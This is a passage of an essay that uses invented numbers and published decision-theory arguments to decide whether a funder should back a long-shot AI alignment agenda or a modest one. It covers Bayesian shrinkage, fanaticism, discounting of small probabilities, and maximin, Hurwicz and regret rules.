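Suppose, again for illustration, that agendas comparable to L have a median success probability of 0.1%, with a standard deviation of half a factor of ten. About two-thirds of them then fall between 0.03% and 0.3%. L's advocate says 10%, and such estimates have a standard error of one whole factor of ten. On the logarithmic scale *μ* = −3, *y* = −1, *τ* = 0.5 and *σ* = 1, so

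*w* = 0.25 / 1.25 = 0.2 and the new mean of *x* = −3 + 0.2 × 2 = −2.6.

This corresponds to a median success probability of 0.25%. The mean of *p* is higher because the distribution is lopsided on the ordinary scale. Since the variance of *x* is 0.2, the mean equals the median times *e* raised to the power (ln 10)² × 0.2 / 2, which is about 1.70. The corrected mean is therefore about 0.43%. L's expected risk reduction is 0.068 points, compared with 0.12 for M.

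The funder does not have to lower the estimate further to account for L having come top of a list. Smith and Winkler showed that someone who corrects every estimate this way and then picks the highest should not expect to be disappointed, if the prior and the error sizes are right.

Whether a factor of ten is a fair estimate of an advocate's error is a matter of judgement, but outsiders seldom check the claims on which such estimates rest. In a pilot study, *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked at ten alignment papers and found none that cited an independent replication, outside audit or external test of its central claim. Only one person coded the papers, and with so small a sample, the true share that cite such a check could be as high as 28%. Even so, an advocate who overrates the field's results will not often come across a published check on them.

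### Karnofsky's argument

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, made the same case to donors in a 2011 essay, *Why We Can't Take Expected Value Estimates Literally (Even When They're Unbiased)*. He argued that donors should combine a charity's estimated value per dollar with a prior about how much good such giving usually does, rather than simply give to the charity with the highest estimate. The rougher the estimate, the less it should move them from that prior.

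In the invented example, the advocate's claim hardly matters. If the advocate had said 1% instead of 10%, L's corrected mean would be 0.27% instead of 0.43%. If the advocate had claimed to be certain of success, the corrected mean would be 0.68%, which is still below break-even. A bigger claim can even lead to a smaller corrected value if its likely error grows with it. For example, if the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and an estimate *X* has a standard error of *X*, the corrected value is *X* / (1 + *X*²), which is 0.5 when *X* is 1 and only about 0.1 when *X* is 10.

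Karnofsky later described cluster thinking, a looser method with a similar result. A decision-maker looks at a question from several perspectives and limits how much any uncertain one can count. *The best cause will disappoint you*, a 2026 introduction to the optimizer's curse by the blogger titotal, quotes his example. A weak argument that animal welfare is 100,000 times as promising as fighting global poverty gets no more weight than a weak argument that it is ten times as promising. Karnofsky also set a higher bar for unusual conclusions. He presented this method as a workable approximation to ideal reasoning. A funder who followed it would be slow to back L because of a single large estimate, whoever supplied it.

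### Plans that need several lucky breaks

An advocate who reports a 10% chance may also be taking for granted that developers will keep building the kind of network L was designed for, or that powerful AI is still fifteen years away. The figure is then the chance of success if those assumptions hold, and the funder needs to multiply it by the chance that they do.

In the invented example, L stays ahead of M as long as the chance that all its unstated assumptions hold is at least 7.5%. Two independent assumptions with a 30% chance each leave L with a 0.9% chance of success, just above the break-even point of 0.75%. A third such assumption lowers it to 0.27%, which puts L behind M.

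Yudkowsky warned against planning around convenient assumptions in "Death with Dignity", a 2022 essay about humanity's prospects with AI. Someone who thinks the likely future is hopeless may plan for a less likely one in which there is something useful to do. If they do this repeatedly, each new assumption can seem reasonable once they have accepted the others, and the plan ends up fitting a world that almost certainly does not exist.

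Working on something that helps only in unlikely circumstances can be reasonable, but it is a mistake to claim the full payoff without including the probability of those circumstances in *p*. A critic can make the opposite mistake by dividing an agenda into a dozen steps and giving each an even chance, which makes almost any plan look hopeless. This ignores that early successes often make later ones more likely, and that researchers can find another route when one is blocked. Modest agendas also have hidden assumptions. For instance, chain-of-thought monitoring works only while a model's written reasoning has something to do with what the model does.

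### How far to trust the correction

The correction depends on the prior, and people disagree about the prior almost as much as about L. Ben-Haim raises this problem when he asks where the probability distributions are supposed to come from. Some organisations can draw them from data. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) studies the same bias at Meta, where experiments that the company selects for launch tend to have exaggerated results, and uses priors drawn from data to correct for it. A funder of alignment research has no such record of long shots that succeeded or failed, so "comparable agendas" could mean anything from ambitious mathematics programmes to failed technology companies.

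Fairly small changes to the prior are enough to change the answer:

| Change to the invented assumptions | Corrected mean of *p* | L's expected risk reduction | Better agenda |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.43% | 0.068 points | M |
| Advocate's error is two factors of ten | 0.24% | 0.039 points | M |
| Comparable agendas have a median of 0.2% | 0.74% | 0.119 points | about equal |
| Advocate's error is half a factor of ten | 1.39% | 0.223 points | L |

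L and M would also be equal if the spread of comparable agendas had a standard deviation of about 0.62 instead of 0.5. Nobody knows the success rates of alignment agendas precisely enough to tell 0.5 from 0.62. Cotton-Barratt's model of problems of unknown difficulty suggests that a large enough effort has a several per cent chance of success, which would make a median of 0.1% look very pessimistic.

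Discussion may not settle the matter. FRI brought together 22 people who disagreed about the risk of an AI catastrophe by 2100, with one group putting it at 25% and the other at 0.1%. They spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the subject and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments, but they barely changed their estimates. Answering the best short-term question they could find was expected to close only about one percentage point of the gap. They were arguing about the size of the danger, not about a research agenda, but a dispute over the right prior for L could easily persist in the same way.

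A funder can also accidentally apply the correction twice. An advocate who started from a low base rate and then considered the evidence has already made part of this correction. The head of ARC may have reached the 10% estimate for ARC's programme this way. Before correcting an estimate, a funder should ask what chance the advocate would have given a typical agenda of the same kind.

M's payoff needs correcting too, because correcting only the more speculative agenda would give M an unfair advantage. The payoff of 0.2 points is a guess about a catastrophe that nobody has observed, and if M is the best-looking of many modest agendas, the guess is probably too high. Suppose that comparable modest agendas have a median payoff of 0.02 points, and that the spread and error are the same as for L's success probability. M's corrected payoff is then about 0.054 points, and its expected risk reduction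 is 0.032 points. L's break-even probability falls to 0.2%, so L, at 0.43%, is ahead again. But L's payoff is also a guess. If it should be 8 points instead of 16, L's expected risk reduction is 0.034 points, almost the same as M's.

A more basic problem is that the bell curve gives almost no probability to real outliers. Under the invented prior, only about one comparable agenda in 30,000 has a 10% or greater chance of success. That is a very confident assumption about research that hardly anyone has tried, and it is why even a claim of certain success could not bring L up to break-even.

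Suppose instead that one agenda in a hundred really has a 10% chance of success, and the rest follow the original prior. An advocate's estimate of 10% is about 5.5 times as likely for one of these exceptional agendas as for an ordinary one, so hearing it raises the chance that L is exceptional from 1% to about 5.3%. L's corrected mean is then 5.3% × 10% + 94.7% × 0.43%, or about 0.93%, which gives L a higher expected value than M. On these numbers the funder should back L, even though the advocate is probably still wrong about it.

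## Fanaticism and the case for ignoring small probabilities

A funder who chooses long shot L, with a 0.93% chance of success, over modest agenda M should expect L to fail and is giving up an agenda that would probably have worked. Critics of expected-value reasoning sometimes call such choices fanatical, though philosophers use the word for a much more extreme view.

*In Defense of Fanaticism* (Wilkinson 2022) defines fanaticism as the view that, for any probability ε above zero, however tiny, and any finite value *v*, however large, there is a finite value *V* such that a chance ε of getting *V*, and otherwise nothing, is better than getting *v* for certain. *V* can depend on ε and *v*, so the prize can be as large as necessary. Someone who would give up a sure good for a one-in-a-million chance of a large enough prize, but never for a one-in-a-trillion chance, however large the prize,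 is not a fanatic.

Wilkinson's main example is a choice between two ways to spend $2,000. One prevents a death from malaria for certain. The other pays for research into computing with positronium, an exotic form of matter, which has a tiny chance of allowing infinitely many blissful lives in the far future. Expected value theory favours the research even if its chance of success is 1 in 10^100. The lowest chance of success in the range invented for L is much higher, at 1 in 100,000.

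People can reject fanaticism without accepting the opposite extreme, anti-fanaticism. Tarsney (2023), in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, describes anti-fanaticism as the view that rationality sometimes requires people to refuse a tiny chance of a better outcome, however good that outcome is. A permissive view falls between the two, holding that rationality requires neither taking such a chance nor refusing it.

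Most people find fanaticism absurd, and Wilkinson shares the intuition but does not trust it. In one study he cites, many people thought an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm was no worse than one with no risk. In another, people would pay nothing to insure against a 1% chance of catastrophic loss. These errors concern probabilities like L's, so L may seem an obviously foolish bet partly because people tend to treat 1% as zero.

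### The devil's trades

*A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (Beckstead and Thomas, 2023) shows that avoiding fanaticism has unwelcome consequences. It imagines a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to swap it for a ticket that gives ten years with probability 0.999. He then keeps offering new trades, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. Every trade looks excellent. But after accepting 50,000 of them, the person dies that night, holding a ticket for 10^50,000 years that had less than one chance in 10^21 of working.

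There are three ways to respond:

- Recklessness: the last ticket really is better than the first. For any sure payoff and any positive probability, some finite payoff at that probability is better. This is almost the same as Wilkinson's fanaticism.
- Timidity: at least one of the trades is not worth making. Somewhere a slight fall in probability matters so much that no increase in the payoff, however vast, can make up for it.
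- Non-transitivity: each ticket is better than the one before it, but the last is not better than the first.

These are the only options. If timidity is false, then for any ticket there is a slightly less reliable one that is better because it offers enough extra years. A finite number of these steps can lower the probability from 1 to any level above zero. If "better than" is transitive, the last ticket is better than the first, which is recklessness. The argument does not assume that people should maximise expected value.

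Beckstead and Thomas examine the drawbacks of recklessness and timidity, and leave non-transitivity to other writers. A timid theory must include some basis for refusing a trade, such as an upper limit on value, extreme risk aversion or a policy of ignoring small probabilities, and they find problems with all of these.

One argument concerns a machine that has a 10% chance of being switched on and saving 1,000 lives. On a timid theory, this might be at least as good as a 9.9% chance of saving any number of lives. Suppose engineers redesign the machine so that, if switched on, it saves 10,000 lives, except for a 1% failure rate, in which case it saves 999. This is clearly an improvement. A second redesign saves 100,000 lives normally and 998 if the machine fails. After 1,000 redesigns, the machine has a 9.9% chance of saving 10^1,003 lives and saves nobody if it fails. Each redesign multiplied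 the usual benefit by ten and saved at most one fewer life, so it is hard to see which one was a mistake.

Limits on value also lead to strange decisions about ordinary odds. Suppose that 10^10 years of happy life are already almost as good as any larger number. Someone could then refuse to raise the prize for heads on a fair coin from 10^10 years to 10^80 years because the new bet adds one second of misery if the coin lands tails.

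Recklessness has different problems. For a reckless person, there is a series of prizes so large that a gamble with a half chance of the first, a quarter chance of the second, an eighth chance of the third and so on is better than any prize it can yield. Whatever they won, they would prefer to give it back and play again. Given a few weak assumptions, a reckless person must also prefer any chance of an infinite payoff, however small, to any finite payoff.

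### Distant galaxies and ancient Egypt

The most surprising arguments for fanaticism concern events that nobody can affect. Beckstead and Thomas compare a chance of creating a few lives with a much higher chance of creating many more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that option B has a 0.1% chance of creating 1,000 good lives and option C has a 10% chance of creating a million. C is obviously better if more good lives are better.

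Now suppose that another galaxy will contain 1,000 extra lives in exactly the cases where C would succeed, whichever option anyone chooses. Counting both galaxies, C gives a 10% chance of 1,001,000 extra lives, while B gives a 10.1% chance of 1,000. Any timid theory will fail to rank C above B in some case of this form, because B has the slightly higher probability. C is obviously better without the other galaxy, so lives that the choice cannot affect have changed the decision.

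Wilkinson reaches a similar conclusion using stochastic dominance, a principle that Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, develops into a general theory of decision. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach any given level of value, and more likely to reach some level. For example, an option with a one-third chance of 2 units and a one-third chance of 1 unit dominates an option with a one-half chance of 1 unit, because it is more likely to give at least 1 unit (two-thirds against one-half) and to give 2 (one-third against zero). Almost everyone who works on the subject accepts that the dominant option is better, whatever they think about risk.

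Critics first raised the example of ancient Egypt against the theory that the best world is the one with the highest average well-being. On that theory, whether it is good to have a child can depend on how happy the ancient Egyptians were. Wilkinson argues that people who reject fanaticism have the same problem if they judge outcomes by the total value in the world.

Suppose such a person thinks that a tiny chance ε of a vast prize is no better than a sure benefit *v*. They are also uncertain how much value ancient Egypt contained, which neither option affects. The sure benefit helps total value reach a given level only if the background value falls short of that level by no more than *v*, while the vast prize can make up almost any shortfall. When the background uncertainty is spread widely enough, a shortfall that small is so unlikely that the risky option has the better chance of reaching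 every level. The risky option then stochastically dominates the safe one, so the person has to take a bet they rejected before considering their uncertainty about Egypt.

He then replaces Egypt with the ancient Indus Valley, about which historians know less, and supposes that years of research could reveal exactly how much value it contained. If a known amount of past value should not affect the choice, the person can predict that they will reject the risky option whatever the research finds. But before they do the research, stochastic dominance requires them to prefer the risky option. Wilkinson thinks this is worse than accepting fanaticism.

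Russell (2021) replies in *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* that the general principles behind both arguments conflict with fanaticism. The argument about distant galaxies relies on separability, the principle that adding the same distant events to two options never changes which is better. Russell shows that separability contradicts stochastic dominance if all that matters is the number of happy lives.

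His proof uses a game, W, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. W creates two lives if this happens on the first toss, four if it happens on the second, eight on the third, and so on. A separate coin decides the results of two other games, X and Y. If it lands heads, X creates one life and Y creates one fewer than twice as many as W. If it lands tails, X and Y swap results. X and Y each have a half chance of one life, a quarter chance of three and an eighth chance of seven, and so on, so W stochastically dominates both. By separability, a copy of W in each of two galaxies should be better than X in one and Y in the other. But X and Y together always create twice as many lives as W, the same total as two copies of W.

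The Indus Valley argument relies on a different principle: if one option would be no better than another whatever someone learned in answer to a question, then it is no better now. Russell proves that this principle, combined with stochastic dominance, implies that fanaticism is false. Fanaticism allows gambles that are better than every prize they can yield. Suppose one such gamble is slightly better than another. Every prize it could yield is still worse than the other gamble, so the principle implies that it was not better beforehand, which is a contradiction.

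Weaker principles, such as separability for gambles with a finite number of outcomes, can still support fanaticism. Russell asks why anyone should believe the weak versions if the intuitive reasons for them also support the strong versions, which fail. He does not claim to know whether fanaticism is true, and he finds every consistent view strange. A funder choosing between L and M can leave the question open, because their choice differs from the philosophers' examples in two ways.

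### L's payoff has a ceiling

Someone who defends the positronium research can answer any fall in its chance of success by imagining a larger prize. L's advocate cannot do this, because the most an alignment agenda can do is to remove the whole risk of catastrophe. In the invented example, that is 20 percentage points. Even if L removed all of it, L would beat M only if

*p* × 20 > 0.12, or *p* > 0.6%.

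If L eliminated all of the risk instead of 80% of it, its break-even probability would fall only from 0.75% to 0.6%. Below 0.6%, L is worse than M however well it would work if it succeeded. A funder can therefore reject the psychic mediums in *AI Safety via Luck* without estimating how much they would reduce the risk.

As in the original break-even calculation, the total risk cancels, so the 0.6% limit is the same whether the risk is 20% or 5%.

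The ceiling does depend on the rival agenda. If M had a 60% chance of removing only a millionth of the risk, a perfect agenda could beat it with a success probability of less than one in a million. Choosing the perfect agenda would still not be fanatical in Wilkinson's sense, because the funder would be giving up almost nothing. Fanaticism is disturbing because it requires people to give up any sure good, however large.

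The ceiling remains however valuable humanity's future is. Tarsney quotes an estimate by the philosopher Nick Bostrom that a future civilisation could support at least 10^52 human lives in digital form. If avoiding catastrophe is worth 10^52 lives, it is worth that much whether L or M does it, so multiplying both sides of the comparison by 10^52 leaves L and M in the same order.

### When there are only two outcomes

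L and M also change the probability of the same outcome, rather than M providing one good and L a chance of a different one. Whichever agenda the funder chooses, a catastrophe will either happen or not, and the choice slightly changes the odds.

| The funder's choice (invented) | Chance of avoiding catastrophe |
|---|---|
| Neither agenda | 80% |
| M | 80.12% |
| L, if *p* is 10% | 81.6% |
| L, if *p* is 1% | 80.16% |
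| L, if *p* is 0.75% | 80.12% |
| L, if *p* is 0.1% | 80.016% |

Tarsney makes the same point about existential risk in general, using voting as an analogy. A voter's candidate usually has a middling chance of winning, which one vote raises very slightly, so it would be a mistake to say the candidate has a tiny chance of victory. Similarly, humanity in the invented example has an 80% chance of survival without L and an 80.16% chance with it, so its survival does not depend on a 1% long shot.

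If survival and catastrophe are the only possible outcomes and the funder accepts the probabilities, the option with the higher chance of survival stochastically dominates the other. It is more likely to give the better outcome, and both options are certain to give a result at least as good as catastrophe. A funder whose decision rule respects stochastic dominance must therefore choose L if *p* is above 0.75% and M if it is below.

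Putting an upper limit on utility doesn't change how the options rank when the only possible outcomes are catastrophe and survival. If catastrophe has a utility of 0 and survival a utility of 1, an option's expected utility is the chance of survival under it. Changing the 1 to 10 or to 10^52 multiplies every option's expected utility by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same. A limit can matter when some good futures are astronomically better than others, because it can reduce the gap between them.

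Ordinary risk aversion makes no difference either. The philosopher Lara Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility theory allows a cautious person to give extra weight to bad outcomes by transforming the probabilities, for instance by squaring the chance of survival. M then scores 0.8012², or about 0.6419, and L at *p* = 1% scores 0.8016², or about 0.6426. L remains ahead because any increasing function preserves the order.

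This is surprising because L is a riskier research project than M, since it will probably produce nothing the funder wanted. But a person who is cautious about catastrophe has no reason to prefer a project that usually succeeds if it leaves catastrophe more likely.

The argument needs agreed probabilities, because a funder who cannot settle on a value of *p* also cannot say which option has the higher chance of survival.

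### Where the two-outcome argument fails

Futures without a catastrophe may differ enormously in value, and L and M might lead to different ones. Suppose that people who survive because of M have an ordinary future, while those who survive because of L have a flourishing one. If *p* is 0.1%, M adds 0.12 points to the chance of an ordinary future and L adds 0.016 points to the chance of a flourishing one. Neither dominates, because survival is more likely with M but flourishing is more likely with L.

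L now has the higher expected value only if flourishing is worth more than 7.5 times as much as ordinary survival. If flourishing is worth 100 times as much, L's expected value is much higher than M's. If the funder's utility function has a limit that makes flourishing count for only five times as much, M's is higher.

L's payoff also no longer has a ceiling. Even if *p* were one in a billion, L would still beat M if flourishing were worth more than 7.5 million times as much as ordinary survival, and L's advocate could always propose a future that good. A funder who hears this kind of argument should ask why L would lead to a better future than M. If both agendas only let humanity survive, and what happens afterwards does not depend on which one succeeded, the original argument still works, because the funder can treat the range of possible futures as one uncertain prize that both agendas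 make more likely.

Permanent captivity under a hostile AI might be much worse than extinction. If L prevented only extinction and M sometimes prevented captivity, the funder would have to compare very different harms. The trilemma also applies to bad outcomes, where a reckless person accepts many years of certain suffering to avoid a tiny chance of vastly more. Beckstead and Thomas find it especially implausible that there is a limit to how bad things can be, because extra years of misery do not seem to matter less as they accumulate.

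The two-outcome argument also fails if the funder compares alignment research with something outside AI, such as preventing malaria. Malaria prevention makes the world better whether or not a catastrophe follows, so there are at least four outcomes. The funder must then weigh a small but certain improvement against a small change in the odds of survival.

Some of these comparisons do not need astronomical values. Suppose that the catastrophe would kill eight billion people and that, as in Wilkinson's example, preventing a death from malaria costs $2,000. Even at *p* = 0.01%, L reduces the chance of catastrophe by 0.0016 percentage points, which saves 128,000 lives on average, not counting anyone born later. Preventing that many deaths from malaria would cost $256 million, so if L cost less than that, it would save more people on average than spending the same money on malaria.

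Bostrom, by contrast, argues that if the future could contain 10^52 lives, then even with only a 1% chance that this figure is right, reducing existential risk by a billionth of a billionth of a percentage point has a higher expected value than saving a billion lives. Tarsney finds this conclusion as counterintuitive as the invented gambles. A person could reject it and still think that reducing the risk by 0.0016 percentage points is worth $200 million.

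Bounding utility is supposed to prevent a tiny reduction in extinction risk from outweighing a certain benefit for people alive today, but it can fail to do so. Tarsney considers a person who thinks that extinction is fairly unlikely and that humanity will otherwise probably have a very good future. If utility has an upper limit, saving one more life adds almost nothing to a world that is already close to the limit, while preventing extinction takes the world from a poor outcome to an excellent one. Such a person may therefore still prefer the tiny reduction in extinction risk.

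Background uncertainty may also favour the long shot. Tarsney's 2019 paper shows that an option with a higher expected value can dominate a safer one when people are uncertain enough about how much value the rest of the universe contains. This happens less easily when the higher expected value depends on a very small chance of a very large prize, so the principle allows people to refuse the most extreme gambles but requires them to accept many others. According to Wilkinson, Tarsney argues that the requirement applies in a wide range of cases with probabilities of at least one in a billion. L's chance of averting a catastrophe exceeds that even if its success probability is only 0.001%, because 0.001% × 16% is 1.6 in a million. But the result applies only to people who care about the total value in the universe, so a funder who does not think about the choice in those terms need not accept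 it.

### Ignoring small probabilities

A more direct way to avoid fanaticism is to treat very small probabilities as zero. The mathematician Nicolaus Bernoulli suggested this in a 1714 letter. The philosopher Bradley Monton defends it today and calls it Nicolausian discounting.

Monton's main argument, as Wilkinson reports it, is that maximising expected value is usually defended on the grounds that it works well in the long run, when good and bad luck average out, but people live only once and few of them will make enough decisions for a tiny chance to pay off. Wilkinson replies that the moral value of the world depends on the choices of countless people, so their luck can average out even if each person's does not.

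This reply is weaker for a catastrophe that can happen only once, because all the funders share the same result. But Monton's argument does not favour M over L either, because there is no long run in either case. Funding M gives the world one attempt with an 80.12% chance of survival, and funding L at *p* = 1% gives it one attempt with an 80.16% chance.

Another argument, from the philosopher Nick Smith, is that because people cannot calculate probabilities with perfect precision, they should be allowed to ignore an event whose probability is close enough to zero, just as they can ignore one whose probability is zero. Wilkinson answers that the same tolerance would have to apply to the new limit. If people can ignore probabilities below some limit ε, they can also ignore those below 2ε, then 3ε, and eventually all probabilities.

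The simplest version of discounting also depends on how someone describes the possibilities. Beckstead and Thomas give the example of a 50% chance of ten happy years. This is far above any sensible threshold as a single outcome, but if someone divides it into the many slightly different ways those years might go, each one falls below the threshold and the whole chance is ignored.

The choice between L and M shows how much this can matter. Suppose that L's success probability is 0.9% and the funder ignores anything less likely than 1%:

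| What the funder applies the 1% threshold to (invented) | L | M | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agenda reaching its research goal | 0.9%, ignored | 60%, counted | M |
| The agenda averting a catastrophe | 0.144%, ignored | 0.12%, ignored | Neither |
| The world avoiding catastrophe | 80.144%, counted | 80.12%, counted | L |

Discounting small probabilities favours M only if the funder discounts the chance of the research result but not the payoff it is multiplied by. M's 0.2-point payoff is a small probability too, so a consistent funder would also have to ignore it. I can't see a good reason to discount the chance of the result and not the payoff.

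Beckstead and Thomas describe a better version called tail discounting. It ignores the best and worst outcomes of each option, up to some small total probability, except to break ties. The result no longer depends on how finely the outcomes are divided. But catastrophe has a probability of about 20% in the invented example, so a threshold of 0.01% excludes only a very small part of it, and the ranking of L and M doesn't change. Tarsney notes that tail discounting is just as fanatical as ordinary expected value about lowering the risk of extinction from 50% to very slightly less than 50%. He credits similar points to Petra Kosonen's 2022 thesis, *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Value*, and to work by Pietro Cibinel.

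Tail discounting matters more if L's advantage lies in a flourishing future that nothing else could bring about. With *p* at 0.1%, that future would have a total probability of 0.016%, so a threshold of 0.1% would exclude it. If that future already had a 30% chance from other causes, the 0.016 percentage points added by L would count in full. So whether L's contribution counts would depend on how likely other people were to bring about the same future.

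Any threshold also treats some very similar bets differently. If the threshold is 0.001%, a 0.0011% chance of a large enough prize still beats any sure benefit. Preferring that bet is almost as objectionable as preferring the ones the threshold rules out.

Tarsney constructs a rule, quantile discounting, that does ignore small changes in middling probabilities. It ranks each option's possible results from worst to best and compares the options at each point in the ranking. An option that is better over nearly the whole range wins, no matter how much worse it is over the rest.

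Quantile discounting could favour M if M also had a small certain benefit, such as making today's AI products more reliable. L at *p* = 1% gives a better result over only 0.04% of the range, the difference between 80.16% and 80.12%, while M's extra benefit makes it better over the other 99.96%. With a threshold of 0.1%, the funder would choose M to get better products, however bad the catastrophe was.

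Tarsney does not recommend the rule, because it can make a person's preferences circular. Suppose someone starts with a guaranteed 1,001 units of some good, and there are 1,000 equally likely futures. The first trade gives them one unit in every future but takes away 1,001 units in the first. The second trade does the same but takes the 1,001 units from the second future, and so on. A person who ignores differences of 0.1% in probability will accept each trade, because it makes them better off in 999 futures out of 1,000. After 1,000 trades, they have gained 1,000 units and lost 1,001 in every future, so they have a guaranteed 1,000 units, which is worse than the 1,001 they started with.

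Every rule that always prefers some sure improvement to a small enough change in the odds has this problem, if there is no best possible outcome and a better sure thing is always preferable to a worse one. Tarsney suggests that people who dislike fanaticism leave some preferences open instead. They could accept many of the trades, but each choice would limit what they could consistently prefer later, so they would stop before exchanging 1,001 units for 1,000.

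Similar trouble arises when many people each ignore their own small contribution. A funder who disregards risk reductions below 0.2 percentage points will reject M, which offers 0.12. Suppose there are 100 independent agendas like M, each with a 60% chance of removing 1% of whatever risk remains. A funder who considers them one at a time will reject them all, even though together they would cut the probability of catastrophe from 20% to about 11%.

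Tarsney cites Lundgren and Stefánsson's corresponding point about danger, that someone who keeps ignoring small risks of disaster can make disaster almost inevitable. The funder could avoid this by assessing all 100 agendas as a group, but the decision would then depend on how they defined the group. A single foundation assessing the whole field would support work that 100 smaller foundations, each assessing one agenda by the same threshold, would all reject.

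Discounting is more useful as a practical safeguard. A funder who knows that people usually make up the very small probabilities they report may decide not to spend time on proposals with a chance of success below one in a million. This saves effort and protects against made-up numbers. The rule does not mean that a reliable estimate of one in a million should count as zero, and it would not exclude L at any probability in the invented range.

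### The wish to make a difference

M may appeal to donors and researchers partly because they want to have achieved something themselves, as well as caring about how the world turns out. M offers a 60% chance that the research will work, while L may offer less than 1%.

M's chance of averting a catastrophe is much lower. If M succeeds, it reduces the probability of catastrophe by 0.2 percentage points, so it averts a catastrophe in one case out of 500. Multiplying by the 60% chance of success gives 0.12%. In the other 99.88% of cases, either there would have been no catastrophe anyway or M does not prevent it, so in this sense M is a long shot too.

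At L's break-even probability of 0.75%, L and M each have a 0.12% chance of making the difference. Someone who only wants to be the one who prevents the catastrophe therefore has no reason to prefer M, even if they are very averse to making no difference.

The funder can still prefer M if they value a reduction in risk as an achievement in its own right. Suppose they value each reduction by its square root, so a reduction four times as large counts for only twice as much. M is then worth 0.60 × √0.2, or 0.27, while L at 0.75% is worth 0.0075 × √16, or 0.03. L would need a success probability of about 6.7% to match M. Many people may feel this way about the choice, but the funder is being cautious about the wrong thing. Reducing the risk matters because it could prevent a catastrophe, and a 16-point reduction prevents eighty times as many catastrophes, on average, as a 0.2-point reduction.

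The chance to see their research succeed can still be a good reason for a person to choose M. Success may keep them motivated, help their career or show them whether they are suited to the work. These benefits to the person, and perhaps to their later research, can be added to M's value without changing how anyone counts catastrophes.

Judging actions by the difference they make has a further problem when their effects are unpredictable. Hilary Greaves and colleagues raise objections that concern risk-averse people, but Beckstead and Thomas think these objections apply to all timid theories. Tarsney mentions that if history is sensitive enough to small changes, almost any choice has a substantial chance of causing a catastrophe and an almost equal chance of preventing one. The difference a person makes could then be much larger than it looks.

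Suppose that funding M has a 5.12% chance of preventing a catastrophe and a 5% chance of causing one. Funding M then raises the chance of survival from 80% to 80.12%. But a funder who gives the harm they cause one and a half times as much weight as the harm they prevent would compare 5.12 with 7.5 and refuse to fund M. By the same reasoning, they would refuse to fund L and could hardly justify buying malaria nets.

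## Worst-case and regret rules for when no probability is trusted

Suppose the funder will say only that L's success probability *p* is between 0.001% and 10%, and won't call any part of that range more likely than another. L's expected risk reduction is then between 0.00016 and 1.6 points, while M's is still 0.12. Several decision rules require only the two ends of the range, but they lead to very different conclusions about L.

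### Judging each agenda by its worst case

Maximin picks the option whose worst case is best. A funder who applies it to events themselves cannot use it to choose between L and M, because both have the same worst case, in which the research fails and a catastrophe follows.

*Maxmin Expected Utility with Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1989) applies the rule to probabilities instead. The decision-maker calculates each option's expected utility under every probability distribution in a set, then judges the option by its lowest result. M's lowest result is 0.12 points and L's is 0.00016, so M wins. If returns are proportional to funding, M also gets the whole budget, since every dollar moved from M to L lowers the worst-case result. The result would be the same if M's success probability could be anything from 30% to 90%, because M's worst case would be 0.06 points, still hundreds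 of times L's.

Gilboa and Schmeidler derive this rule from assumptions about preferences, including one they call uncertainty aversion. Suppose someone is indifferent between betting on red and betting on black when a ball is drawn from an urn with unknown proportions of each. If they toss a fair coin to choose the bet, their chance of winning is 50% whatever the urn contains. An uncertainty-averse person likes this mixture at least as much as either bet alone. Gilboa and Schmeidler also assume that mixing two options with the same sure thing, in the same proportions, never reverses a preference between them. Anyone who meets these conditions and a few standard ones chooses as if they had a set of probabilities and judged each option by the probabilities in the set least favourable to it. The theorem does not settle which probabilities a reasonable person should put in the set.

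Maximin's weakness is that almost no evidence can change its result. If new work raised the highest defensible value of *p* from 10% to 90%, a maximin funder would still give L nothing. L would get funding only if the lowest defensible value rose above 0.75%. *Decision Theory for Treatment Choice Problems with Partial Identification* (2023) proves the stronger result that, in a class of policy problems where even unlimited data would leave a policy's effects uncertain, maximin decision-makers keep the status quo regardless of the data.

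### Weighting the best case and the worst

In 1951 the economist Leonid Hurwicz proposed a compromise, which *Hurwicz's Criterion of Realism and decision-making under massive uncertainty* (2020) explains. The decision-maker chooses a weight *h* between 0 and 1 for the best case and gives each option the score

*h* × best case + (1 − *h*) × worst case.

M scores 0.12 for any *h*. L scores higher when *h* is above (0.12 − 0.00016) / (1.6 − 0.00016), or about 7.5%, so a funder needs only slight optimism to choose L. If the upper limit on *p* were 1% instead of 10%, L's best case would be 0.16 points and *h* would have to exceed 75%.

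Hurwicz showed that looking only at the extremes follows from assumptions that look harmless for someone who knows nothing about which state of the world is real. One is that only the list of possible results matters, so swapping results between states changes nothing. Another is that if each option gives the same result in one state as in another, the decision-maker can merge those two states into one.

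Suppose there are three states. Option A yields 0, 0 and 10 in them, and option B yields 10, 10 and 0. Each option yields the same result in the first two states, so we can merge those states. A then yields 0 and 10, and B yields 10 and 0. These are the same results in a different order, so A and B are equally good. Reordering B's original results gives 0, 10 and 10, which must then be exactly as good as 0, 0 and 10. An option that yields 0, 5 and 10 falls between those two, so it is also equally good, which means the middle result never matters.

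Most people would say that 0, 10 and 10 is better than 0, 0 and 10, because it is never worse and sometimes better. Adding that requirement makes the assumptions contradict one another. A reader of the post draws the natural conclusion that someone who refuses to assign probabilities has no principled way to decide how much the middle cases should count.

Mogensen and Thorstad (2022), in *Tough enough?*, object to maximin and Hurwicz's rule because both depend only on one or two extreme probabilities. If 999 experts put L's success probability at 0.001% and one put it at 10%, a funder using either rule would make the same decision as if 999 had put it at 10% and one at 0.001%.

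### Minimising the greatest regret

In decision theory, an option's regret is how far it falls short of the best available option, given how things really are. The minimax regret rule picks the option whose greatest possible regret is smallest.

Suppose first that the funder must give the whole budget to one agenda. If they choose M and *p* is really 10%, they miss 1.6 − 0.12 = 1.48 points of risk reduction. If they choose L and *p* is really 0.001%, they miss just under 0.12 points. The greatest regret is far smaller with L, so a funder following the regret rule chooses L.

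Manski (2025), in *Econometrics for Credible Policy Choice under Uncertainty*, studies the case where the decision-maker can split between options. His main example is a health planner who doesn't know which treatment is better and can give different treatments to different patients. The same reasoning works for a budget if returns are proportional to funding.

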